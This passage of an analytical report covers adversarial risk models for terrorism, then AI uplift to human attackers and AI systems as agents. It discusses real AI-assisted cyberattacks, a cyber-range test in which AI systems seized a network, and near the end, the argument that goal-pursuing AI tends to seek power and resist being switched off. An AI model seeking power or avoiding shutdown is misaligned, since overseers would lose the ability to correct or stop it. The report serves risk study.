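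In a reply to a draft of the committee's review, DHS (2008) denied that it had ignored terrorists' intelligence. It said that its experts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities, and that one committee member had agreed at a meeting that this could account for an intelligent opponent. The department also objected that the proposed models assumed terrorists would know which choices do the most damage. It argued that a biological attack has many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and that even the government's models, which were better than anything terrorists would have, could not always predict them. A realistic model would need the consequences that terrorists *expect*, which are even harder to find out.

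DHS was right about this. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders didn't realise that their biological weapons would hurt nobody, so a model of a perfectly informed attacker would have predicted their choices poorly. But the department's argument for using the experts' probabilities is weaker. Even if an expert accounts for everything terrorists knew about American defences in 2006, the resulting probability applies only to those defences. To estimate the effect of a new vaccine stockpile, the department would have to ask the experts for new probabilities for that stockpile and every alternative.

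The department added that specialists disagreed about whether event trees suit terrorism. It had asked two of them, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, to poll leading risk analysts and review the literature, and they reported a real debate. It also pointed out that the committee's own interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". It accepted only one mathematical mistake, which it had since corrected and which it said had not affected the results.

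DHS publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. Probabilistic risk assessment remained in use for deliberate threats after the debate, and the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) still includes it among the available methods.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

American agencies also used a much simpler formula to decide which buildings, bridges and power stations to protect:

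risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. The calculation for the two sites used this formula, with threats of 0.7 and 0.3.

One of the objections that the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published in 2008 to the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence" is that the three factors are not independent, because attackers prefer targets that are both weak and valuable. Suppose that a stadium's security is equally likely to be good or bad, and that attackers can tell which. If it is bad, the chance of an attack is 0.4 and the chance that an attack succeeds is 0.8. If it is good, the figures are 0.1 and 0.2. An analyst who can't tell would multiply the average threat, 0.25, by the average vulnerability, 0.5, and get a 12.5 per cent chance of a successful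 attack. The true figure is the average of 0.4 × 0.8 and 0.1 × 0.2, which is 17 per cent.

Cox also argued that the formula can't show an agency how to spend its money, because a score measures the size of a risk, not how much of it a given sum would remove. A million dollars might cut the score of a huge, open railway station from 50 to 49, but that of a small laboratory that needs a better lock from 10 to 2. The agency also can't add up the scores of separate sites to get the total risk, since one group may be considering all of them and attack only one. If the agency protects the first site on its list, the scores of the others may rise.

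His last objection was that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous. "Threat" could mean the chance of an attack under present defences or under the ones the agency is planning. The formula is easier to justify if an analyst recalculates the threat for each possible defence, but this requires a model of how the attacker chooses.

Cox later extended the argument with Gerald Brown, who had served on the committee that reviewed the DHS assessment. They pointed out that attackers may have information that the defender lacks. An expert who is right about plots on average can still be badly wrong about one whose organisers have already tested their plan. GIT Sicherheit's list of articles on the subject, *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis*, includes their paper and one on probabilistic methods by Ezell, von Winterfeldt, Steven Bennett, who managed the DHS assessment, and two colleagues. Some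 people therefore took part in both the official dispute and the academic one, so the journal articles are not independent verdicts on it.

### The game-theoretic answer

An analyst can work out the threat using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a Stackelberg game, one side moves first and the other sees that move before responding. The analyst finds the attacker's best response to each defence, then picks the defence that leaves the defender best off after that response. This reasoning favoured splitting the guards in the two-site example.

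The defender can do better by hiding the guards' movements. Suppose they all go to A on one randomly chosen day in three and split up on the others. An attack on A then has an expected loss of

(10 + 25 + 25) ÷ 3 = 20

and so does an attack on B, where the three figures are 30, 15 and 15. The attacker gains nothing by preferring either site, and the expected loss is 20 instead of 25. This works even if the attacker learns how often the guards split up, as long as nobody reveals the plan for a particular day. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

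Police use unpredictability against terrorists. *A comparison of Project Servator and routine stop and search outcomes* describes a policing scheme that aims to convince terrorists they can't predict when and where they will meet security officers. It also summarises research that found terrorists, like other criminals, look for information about security and keep several targets in mind. This supports the idea that attackers adapt, although the research also found that fear and nerves impair their decisions.

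These calculations assume that the attacker also values the sites at 100 and 60, agrees about the chances of success, and wants as much damage as possible. In a Stackelberg game, the attacker sees the defence, so it doesn't need to know the defender's values, but the defender has to know the attacker's. When both sides choose at the same time, game theorists usually assume common knowledge, which means that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on without end.

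Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, call this assumption unrealistic for counterterrorism and cybersecurity, where opponents hide what they want and know. In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi relaxed it by letting each player have one of several private "types", with different aims and beliefs. But his players still had to assign the same probabilities to the types, which a terrorist group and a government are unlikely to do.

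Banks and colleagues also point out that some games have more than one equilibrium, and the theory may not predict which one the players will reach. They add that experiments have repeatedly found that people don't behave as the theory prescribes, and that assuming opponents will choose the most damaging attack leads to expensive defences against opponents who may be less ruthless or less calculating.

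The advantage of this pessimism is that if the guards split up, the expected loss from an attack can't exceed 25, whatever the attacker wants or believes. That guarantee may be useful to a defender who knows almost nothing about the attacker. But if the attacker always goes for A, splitting the guards leaves the loss at 25, when they could have held it to 10.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA), which dates from 2009, lets a defender use whatever she knows about the attacker without pretending to know everything. The analyst takes the defender's side only, and describes the attacker's aims, beliefs and way of reasoning with probabilities. The defender then chooses the defence with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good or bad she considers a result:

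expected utility of d = Σₐ Σₛ u(d, a, s) × p(s | d, a) × p(a | d)

Here d is a defence, a is an attack and s is an outcome, such as success or failure. The defender's utility is u(d, a, s), the probability of the outcome given the defence and the attack is p(s | d, a), and the probability that the attacker chooses a after seeing d is p(a | d). The two Σ signs sum over every possible attack and outcome. An analyst who uses fixed frequencies replaces p(a | d) with a number that is the same for every d.

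Banks and colleagues divide the defender's uncertainty into three kinds. Aleatory uncertainty concerns the outcome once both sides have acted, such as whether an attack on a guarded site succeeds. Epistemic uncertainty concerns facts about the attacker that the defender doesn't know, such as how much they value a particular site or how much money they have. Concept uncertainty concerns how the attacker makes decisions, which may be by calculating carefully, repeating what worked last time or picking a target on impulse.

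Ordinary risk analysis can supply the outcome probabilities, and the defender can examine her own preferences. The attacker's choice is the hardest part to estimate. The usual approach is to simulate it:

1. Draw one possible attacker at random from the defender's beliefs, with particular aims and particular views about what would succeed.
2. Work out what that attacker would do in response to a given defence.
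3. Repeat this thousands of times, and use the share of simulated attackers who choose each attack as its probability.
4. Do the same for every other defence, then put the results into the expected-utility formula.

Suppose the government is sure that the attacker values site A at 100, but thinks their value for B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the guards are all at A, an attack there is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the attacker, and an attack on B is worth half the value they place on B. They will attack B if they value it above 20, and about 80 per cent of the simulated attackers do. The expected loss is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26. If the guards split up, the simulated attackers all choose A, for an expected loss of 25, so splitting the guards is slightly better.

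Suppose the government instead believes that the attacker's value for B is at most 60. Only two-thirds of the simulated attackers would then move to B, and guarding only A would be the better choice, with a loss of about 23.3. The guards are as effective as before, but the recommendation has changed because the government has a different belief about how much the attacker values B. It may have very little evidence for either belief.

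ARA can also combine different kinds of attacker. Let q be the probability that the attacker adapts and does as much damage as possible, and suppose that otherwise they attack A whatever the guards do. The expected loss from guarding only A is

30q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 20q

while splitting the guards loses 25 either way. The two are equal when q = 0.75, so the government should guard only A unless it is more than 75 per cent sure that the attacker adapts. The threshold is this high because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Splitting the guards against an attacker who is fixed on A costs an extra 15, while guarding only A against one who adapts costs an extra 5.

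The threshold also depends on which targets the attackers who don't adapt choose. If they followed the old pattern, with 70 per cent attacking A and 30 per cent B, the threshold would fall to about 0.55. An official who can't put an exact number on q may still be able to judge whether it is above or below the threshold, which is enough to make the decision.

ARA is closer to game theory than criticisms of game theory's common-knowledge assumption suggest. Banks and colleagues show that ARA and Harsanyi's method give the defender the same answer when the attacker sees the defence before acting. In that case, ARA contributes a practical procedure for deciding which types of attacker to consider and how likely each one is. The two methods can give different answers when each side acts without seeing the other's choice.

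### How far ahead the opponent thinks

If the attacker can't see the guards, they have to guess where the guards are, and the defender has to predict that guess. Analysts often model this with level-k reasoning, in which k is the number of steps a player thinks ahead. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent. A level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent, and so on.

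In the two-site example, a level-0 defender might send every guard to A because it is worth more. A level-1 attacker expects this and attacks B. A level-2 defender anticipates the attack on B and sends every guard there. If guarding only B also cuts the chance of success there to 0.1, the expected loss is 6. But if the attacker thinks one step further, they will attack A, which is now unguarded, and the expected loss is 50.

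Banks and colleagues report that people rarely reason beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess. That gives analysts a reason to stop after two or three steps. But the finding comes from studies of ordinary players, and a group that spends years preparing an attack may think further ahead. Splitting the guards would limit the loss to 25 whatever the attacker's level, so a defender who is unsure of that level may prefer splitting them to guessing.

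### Insiders

An employee who turns against an organisation already knows many of its defences. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, apply ARA to this problem. In their model, the organisation sets its precautions, the insider sees them and decides what to do, and the organisation then responds. They criticise earlier game-theoretic models for leaving out existing precautions, the organisation's culture and whether it identifies the culprit.

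Identifying the attacker matters because stopping one attack may not stop the next. A company may learn that a competitor has its secret designs but not who leaked them. It can tighten its rules, but the leaker still works there and may find another way round them.

Precautions can also make employees more likely to attack. Joshi and colleagues note that staff who feel distrusted or spied on may ignore security rules or find ways to evade them. In a hypothetical example, strict monitoring cuts an insider's chance of success from 40 to 20 per cent, but the resentment it causes raises the yearly chance of an attempt from 2 to 5 per cent. The yearly chance of a successful attack then rises from 0.8 to 1 per cent. An analyst who assumed that the chance of an attempt would stay at 2 per cent would have predicted a fall to 0.4 per cent.

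The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses. Good data on insiders are scarce, partly because many organisations don't report attacks unless the law requires it. The model gives managers a reason to consider resentment, but they will usually have to guess how much of it a new rule will cause.

### Objections to the method

ARA requires many judgements. Besides her own utilities and the chances of each outcome, a defender who expects a level-1 attacker has to estimate what the attacker wants, what they think each attack would achieve, and what they expect her to do. If she expects a level-2 attacker, she has to work out the last of these from three further estimates about how the attacker imagines *her* wants and beliefs. Banks and colleagues suggest stopping when she has no more information and using a "non-informative" distribution, such as a flat one, which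 makes every value equally likely. But the choice between two flat distributions can reverse the decision, as the two ranges for site B showed.

Game theorists need such numbers too, and often more of them. By Joshi and colleagues' count, a simultaneous game with five players requires four probability distributions from an ARA analyst, who supports only one player, and 20 from a Bayesian game theorist, who has to consider what every player believes about every other. An event-tree analyst needs fewer explicit judgements about the attacker's thinking, but only because the experts who supply the attack probabilities make those judgements in private. An ARA analyst at least writes the assumptions down, so a critic can change one and see how the results change.

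The number of calculations also grows very quickly with the number of targets. El-Amine considered a defender and an attacker who each divide their resources among several targets. An exact solution took more than a million computations with two targets and about 10 quadrillion with five. El-Amine developed a faster approximation and tested it on a problem with a known solution, where it chose the right defence. This shows that the method can solve the model, but faster computation can't show whether real attackers behave as the model assumes.

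There is little evidence on that question. El-Amine found that most published applications of ARA are "toy" examples. The most extensive exception was an analysis for a railway company worried about pickpockets and fare evaders. Petty crime is a good test of such models because a railway has enough incidents to compare with the predictions. Catastrophic attacks are too rare for this kind of testing, and a model that predicts fare evasion well may still fail to predict what a cult that wants to start a world war will do.

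Rare attacks also leave a defender with little to learn from as events unfold. Wang and Neil argue that the usual simulations can't take in new evidence in real time, and propose a form of Bayesian network that can. This would help a company that sees attempts to break into its computers every day, but a government facing a possible biological attack might have only a few ambiguous intelligence reports to feed into the network.

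The most serious difficulty is an opponent who doesn't reason as the analyst imagines. In principle, ARA treats this as concept uncertainty. The analyst can give a one-third chance to each of three ways of thinking, or use a psychological theory instead of expected utility. But the simulation can only include attackers the analyst has thought of, and few analysts in 1990 would have included one like Shoko Asahara, who carried on despite repeated failures. Such an attacker may be less dangerous than a careful planner because he wastes so much effort, but he is harder to deter because he may not notice or care that a defence has made his plan hopeless.

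## Measuring what AI adds to human attackers

An analyst who models an adversary has to make assumptions about the tools the adversary can use. AI systems are a new tool that almost anyone can obtain, and their abilities change within months. To measure how much danger they add, the analyst has to compare what attackers could achieve with and without an AI system.

### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

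AI developers test their systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. A system may answer virology questions better than experts, or solve puzzles from hacking competitions. Jackson and colleagues regard such a capability as a source of risk, not a risk in itself. It leads to harm only if somebody wants to misuse it, can get access to it, doesn't already have the skill, and can complete all the other steps of an attack on a real target.

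Uplift is how much a tool raises an attacker's chance of success, or the harm done, compared with not having it. If 4 per cent of attempts succeed without AI and 6 per cent succeed with it, the uplift is a factor of 1.5, or 2 percentage points. Analysts should report both figures, because a tool that raised the chance from one in a million to one in 100,000 would give a tenfold uplift but add far fewer successes than in the first example for the same number of attempts.

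The answer also depends on the baseline, which is what attackers would otherwise use. Shah and colleagues define a capability threshold as a level at which access to an AI system would significantly increase an actor's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. But existing tools now include other AI systems. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, object that most developers compare a new system with the AI already available, which can make a growing danger look like acceptable progress. If each new system raised attackers' chance of success by a fifth relative to the previous one, every comparison would show a modest uplift, but after ten releases the chance would be about six times as high (1.2¹⁰).

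A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to compare it with existing AI, because attackers would still have the older systems if the new one were withheld. But a government that wants to know how much danger AI has added in total needs a baseline without any AI.

AI can also raise risk without improving anyone's chance of success. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the research organisation SaferAI, split the risk from attackers into four factors:

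expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose that 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 5 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by 20 per cent, the loss is multiplied by 1.2⁴, to about $20.7 million. An experiment that measured only the chance of success would show an uplift of 20 per cent, although the expected loss had more than doubled.

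### Six steps from a benchmark to an estimate of harm

The first of six steps in Murray and colleagues' method is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, their initial lists gave 560 combinations, far too many to model. They drop implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence network, and favour attacks that have been common or that AI seems likely to help with. They admit that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, but argue that new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

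In the second step, they turn each scenario into a risk model by breaking down the attack's chance of success by stage. Narrow stages are easier to match to a benchmark but can be harder to estimate. An expert may know how often a government's hackers get into a certain kind of network without knowing the odds for each way in, and any list of ways in will leave some out. The team therefore stops dividing once an expert could reasonably estimate the chance of success at a stage.

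The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the value of every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. The estimates come from past frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and an expert reviews them. To test the review, Murray and colleagues changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who notices deliberate errors may still miss mistakes that he would have made himself.

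Fourth, Murray and colleagues choose indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI system can do. These could be benchmarks, reports of real incidents, red-teaming (in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the system), or uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI. They consider red-teaming and uplift studies the most comprehensive, but both are expensive and go out of date with each new system. They use benchmarks because anyone can rerun them cheaply. A benchmark is useful only if the best systems still fail part of it, because it can't distinguish between systems that all score close to 100 per cent.

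The fifth step connects the indicators to the risk model. No data link a benchmark score to the success of real crimes, so Murray and colleagues ask experts. Typically, they name the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve and ask how likely a criminal group using that system is to complete a given stage of the attack. Experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They first work alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. Analysts can use the resulting curve to look up the estimated risk for a new AI system from its benchmark score.

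In the last step, a computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a range of possible losses, showing how likely each is. Each run takes all its values from one expert, because an expert who is pessimistic about one stage tends to be pessimistic about the others. Multiplying the experts' average for each stage would therefore understate the risk. Multiplying averages also understates the risk when some groups of attackers are much more competent than others.

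### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They range from amateur phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving away money or passwords, to espionage by the most capable states. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, and sabotage of infrastructure fall in between. The paper measures all harm in dollars.

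They used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. For each kind of attack they estimated the yearly loss at three levels of AI: the baseline, the best systems of October 2025, and an imagined system that could reliably solve every task. The best published scores at the time were about 55 to 60 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. AI systems have improved a great deal since, so the middle level no longer represents the best systems available.

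At that middle level, the estimated loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine models, and it rose most for amateur phishing. At the highest level, the estimates were again significantly higher. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. All four factors contributed to the increase. The largest contributor varied by attack, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. A test that measured only success rates would therefore have missed much of the estimated increase.

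The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine of them made the estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for that scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, the team told a chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as each of five invented specialists ("simulated experts"). One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

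The team compared the simulated experts with the human ones on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the loss, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts estimated a far larger increase in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less danger from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though they were told it could solve all the easier ones too. The humans' estimates of total risk always rose with task difficulty. The simulated experts agreed with each other more closely than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because five versions of one chatbot are likely to share the same blind spots.

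In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated loss *fell* when attackers used the AI of 2025. The simulated experts reasoned that clumsy AI tools would get in a skilled attacker's way. This is possible, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities, they calculate the average of an expert's range as

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

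If the baseline for some quantity runs from 1 to 100 and the most likely value is 10, the average is 23.5. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI makes no difference and repeats the 10, but gives a narrower range of 5 to 20. The average falls to about 10.8, so the risk appears to fall by more than half. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, so the two reductions are poor evidence that AI hinders attackers.

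The large increase for phishing also has weak support. Phishing depends on persuading people, while both benchmarks measure technical hacking. The team acknowledges that it had no suitable benchmark for deception, so the simulated experts' estimate is based on inferences from hacking scores and prior assumptions about chatbots.

The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system, with no effective safeguards, and that defenders don't respond. Both assumptions push the estimates up, but the experts' difficulty in allowing for rare, enormous losses may push them down. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The models are more useful for showing where experts disagree. The human experts differed most over quantities, so better data on how many attackers there are and how often they try might improve the estimates more than another hacking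 benchmark.

### Setting a threshold

Developers have to decide when an AI system is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and many publish thresholds for this. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues compared the thresholds for cyberattacks. The table paraphrases some of them and shows which factors in Murray and colleagues' equation each one mainly concerns.

| Developer and level | What the AI system has to do | Factors |
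|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Attempts and chance of success |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Attackers, attempts and chance of success |
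| Amazon, Critical | Enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks that use them | Attackers and chance of success |
| Magic, Critical | Among other things, cut an expert attacker's costs for certain serious attacks to a tenth | Attempts |
| Google, Critical | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | All four |

If a system were found to have reached OpenAI's Critical level, an analyst could conclude that human skill had become much less of an obstacle at the technical stages of an attack. The analyst would still have to estimate how many people would use the system for an attack, how often they would get past its safeguards, and how much damage they would do.

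Jackson and colleagues criticise the thresholds for relying on words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which people will interpret differently. The thresholds also treat risk as either present or absent, and many don't specify the baseline or whether the user is a novice or an expert. OpenAI's first draft framework, in 2023, set a numerical threshold of more than doubling an operator's productivity on important tasks. OpenAI later removed it, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why. They add that developers who focus on spectacular new abilities may overlook gradual improvements in common attacks, which could do more harm in total.

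As a remedy, they propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Analysts would break a threshold into measurable parts, such as the quality of AI-written malicious software, the skill of its users and the strength of the defences. They would give each part an initial probability based on tests, incident reports and expert opinion, and the network would combine these into a probability that the risk is intolerable. New evidence about any part would change that probability.

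A small invented example shows how. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI system gives criminals substantial help. If it does, the chance of intolerable losses is 50 per cent, and otherwise it is 5 per cent. The overall chance is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095

or 9.5 per cent. The system then passes a hacking test that 80 per cent of truly helpful systems pass, along with 20 per cent of the rest. The probability that it is helpful rises to

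(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

and the chance of intolerable losses rises to about 19 per cent. If the developer had agreed to add safeguards at 15 per cent, this one result would be enough to require them. With a stricter test that only 5 per cent of unhelpful systems pass, the figure would be about 34 per cent, so it matters how often a test gives a false alarm.

Analysts can also use the network to work backwards from an intolerable loss to its likeliest causes, or to find which defence would reduce the risk most. But the number of probabilities they need can grow very quickly. If a part has five possible causes, each present or absent, they may need a probability for each of 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or 1,024 if it has ten causes. A standard network also can't include loops, such as attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. No calculation can determine whether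 15 per cent is the right limit. Jackson and colleagues call this a question for society, and note that the people exposed to the risk usually don't control it.

Both approaches use Bayesian networks, but they mainly differ in the question they answer. Murray and colleagues' method suits an insurer or security agency estimating how much a familiar kind of attack might cost next year and deciding which stage to defend. It needs a recognisable sequence of stages and a baseline. Jackson and colleagues' network suits a developer or regulator deciding, as mixed evidence arrives, whether a system has become too dangerous to release without further safeguards. It can include defences from the start, but it covers each attack in less detail. An organisation could use both by putting the loss estimates from several attack models into a threshold network. For an attack unlike any in the past, both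 would depend almost entirely on expert guesses.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Researchers have less need for experts' guesses about uplift when they can measure it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of whether chatbots help beginners do laboratory work related to making a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

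The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher. They had to handle small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. The main question was how many would complete the three central tasks of growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

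Four people in the chatbot group (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The chatbot group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate is taken as exactly 6.6 per cent, the interval allows a true rate with chatbots of about 1.6 to 17 per cent, so the chatbots might have greatly reduced people's chance of success or more than doubled it.

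The result is very uncertain because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without chatbots and 40 per cent with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. One more success in the chatbot group would have made the two rates almost equal. The trial therefore doesn't show that chatbots raise the completion rate, but it can't rule out a large effect.

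On the separate task of growing cells, 69 per cent of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more of the chatbot group than the internet group reached the stage. These stages aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late stage has passed the earlier ones, so a modest early lead could be counted many times.

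After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots would make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect and even a reduction in success, though the model gave an 86 per cent probability that the effect was positive. The model's estimate for completing all three central tasks was only 1.3, so an analyst should not calculate the uplift for three tasks by multiplying 1.4 by itself, which would give 2.7. One likely reason for the lower figure is that the same able participants tended to succeed at each task, with or without a chatbot.

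The chatbots did worse than their benchmark scores suggested they might. They often gave wrong answers about DNA, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Members of both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show manual techniques. Heavy users of the chatbots did no better at growing cells than light users. Experts, or beginners better trained in using the chatbots, might get more from the same systems. The trial can't separate a weakness in the chatbots from a lack of skill in their users.

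In a threat model, this evidence bears on a beginner's chance of completing the practical middle stages of the chain that Sandberg and Nelson described, in which an actor turns data into something living. The trial did not test whether chatbots help people to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, join the tasks into one project or release anything, or whether chatbots lead more people to try. Participants also had a safe, lawful place to work, which a terrorist would lack. On the other hand, the AI systems tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and mention that newer specialist biology systems make fewer mistakes in analysing DNA.

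More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Aum's biologists failed partly because they lacked hands-on skill. An analyst who expects the same lack of skill to stop the next group should check whether online videos have already made those skills easier to learn.

### What real attacks can add

Computer crime provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Jackson and colleagues recount two cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skill extorted 17 organisations in a month, using an AI coding system to break in, steal data and write ransom notes. In the second, a group that Anthropic called GTG-1002 and linked to the Chinese state spied on technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic made this case public in November and said that AI carried out 80 to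 90 per cent of the group's tactical work with little human supervision.

The first case is mainly evidence about the number of attackers, because it suggests that someone without the usual skills can now attempt a serious crime. The second is mainly evidence about attempts per attacker. If people have to do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, a group limited only by its staff's time could run five to ten times as many operations. In practice, other things would also limit it, such as the number of worthwhile targets and the risk of discovery.

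Neither case measures uplift. A state's hackers might have got into the same networks without AI, only more slowly, so we can't infer how much of their success depended on AI from the share of the work it did. Both accounts also come from one company's investigations of attacks that it detected, so they leave out attackers who failed or went undetected.

Tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, are a compromise between benchmarks and real crimes. Participants at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues welcomed the UK AI Security Institute's ranges as closer to real conditions than most tests. A range shows whether an AI system can link many stages of an intrusion, so the results help estimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, not just one stage. Like benchmarks, ranges can't show how many people would try the attack or how much a successful one would cost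 the victim.

Uplift may also become harder to measure from crime records. Databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped to find or exploit them. As more attackers use AI in ways that investigators can't see, researchers will have fewer attacks without AI for comparison. The workshop paper concludes that they may then be able to estimate uplift only by recruiting people and giving the tools to some of them, as Hong and colleagues did. Such an experiment would hardly be possible for an attack by a state's best hackers.

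## Assessing an AI system as the agent

An experiment that gives a chatbot to some people and withholds it from others measures AI only as a tool. To assess the danger from an AI system that takes harmful actions nobody asked for, the analyst has to apply the earlier questions about intent and capability to the system itself.

Analysts lack the usual evidence of intent when the agent is an AI system. Shoko Asahara preached for years and told his lieutenants what he wanted. An AI system has no such history, and what it writes about its own aims comes from the same training as everything else it writes. But an analyst can put the same system in the same situation a thousand times and count how often it takes each action, which nobody could do with Asahara.

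### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Capability is what the system can do if it tries. Propensity is how readily it takes a harmful action that it is able to take. Opportunity is how often it meets a situation where such an action is open to it, which depends on its tools, its access and the tasks people give it. A simple model multiplies them:

harmful successes per year = opportunities × propensity × chance of success

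Suppose, with invented figures, that a system meets 1,000 situations a year in which breaking into another company's computers would help it finish its task. If it tries in 2 per cent of them and succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts, it breaks in twice a year. A new version that tries half as often but succeeds in half of its attempts breaks in five times a year (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5), so it does more damage even though it tries less often.

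Capability tests are designed to measure what an AI system can do, without measuring its propensity to do it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes one such test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated company network with strong defences and told AI systems to take control of part of it. Two OpenAI systems, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newest system needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. AISI had disabled the systems' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration fault gave the attackers a better start than AISI intended. The result is evidence of what these systems can do on such a network when ordered to attack, but not of whether they would attack without the order.

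An AI system can have a propensity to cause harm without anything like human malice. Shah and colleagues count a system as misaligned only if it causes harm *knowingly*, but they use the word very broadly. It includes harm caused by a bias the system has learned as a kind of instinct, and harm from an action that training taught the system was good. An analyst can therefore estimate propensity from behaviour without settling whether the system wants anything.

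### From goals to power-seeking

The main theoretical reason to expect dangerous behaviour from a system that nobody designed to be dangerous runs as follows:

1. Developers build systems that pursue goals, choosing actions for their results and trying another route when one fails.
2. Some things help with almost any goal, such as money, computing power, access to other systems and not being switched off.
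3. A capable system will therefore tend to acquire them, at people's expense if necessary, unless something in its training gives it a strong enough reason not to.
4. Developers can't yet instil that reason reliably.
5. A system capable enough might gain power that people could not take back.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the second step in 2008, and Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence. In a toy example, a system's preferred outcome is equally likely to be any of 100, and switching the system off leads to only one of them. The system then has a reason to stay on in 99 cases out of 100, although none of those goals includes survival. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for idealised agents in certain kinds of environment.

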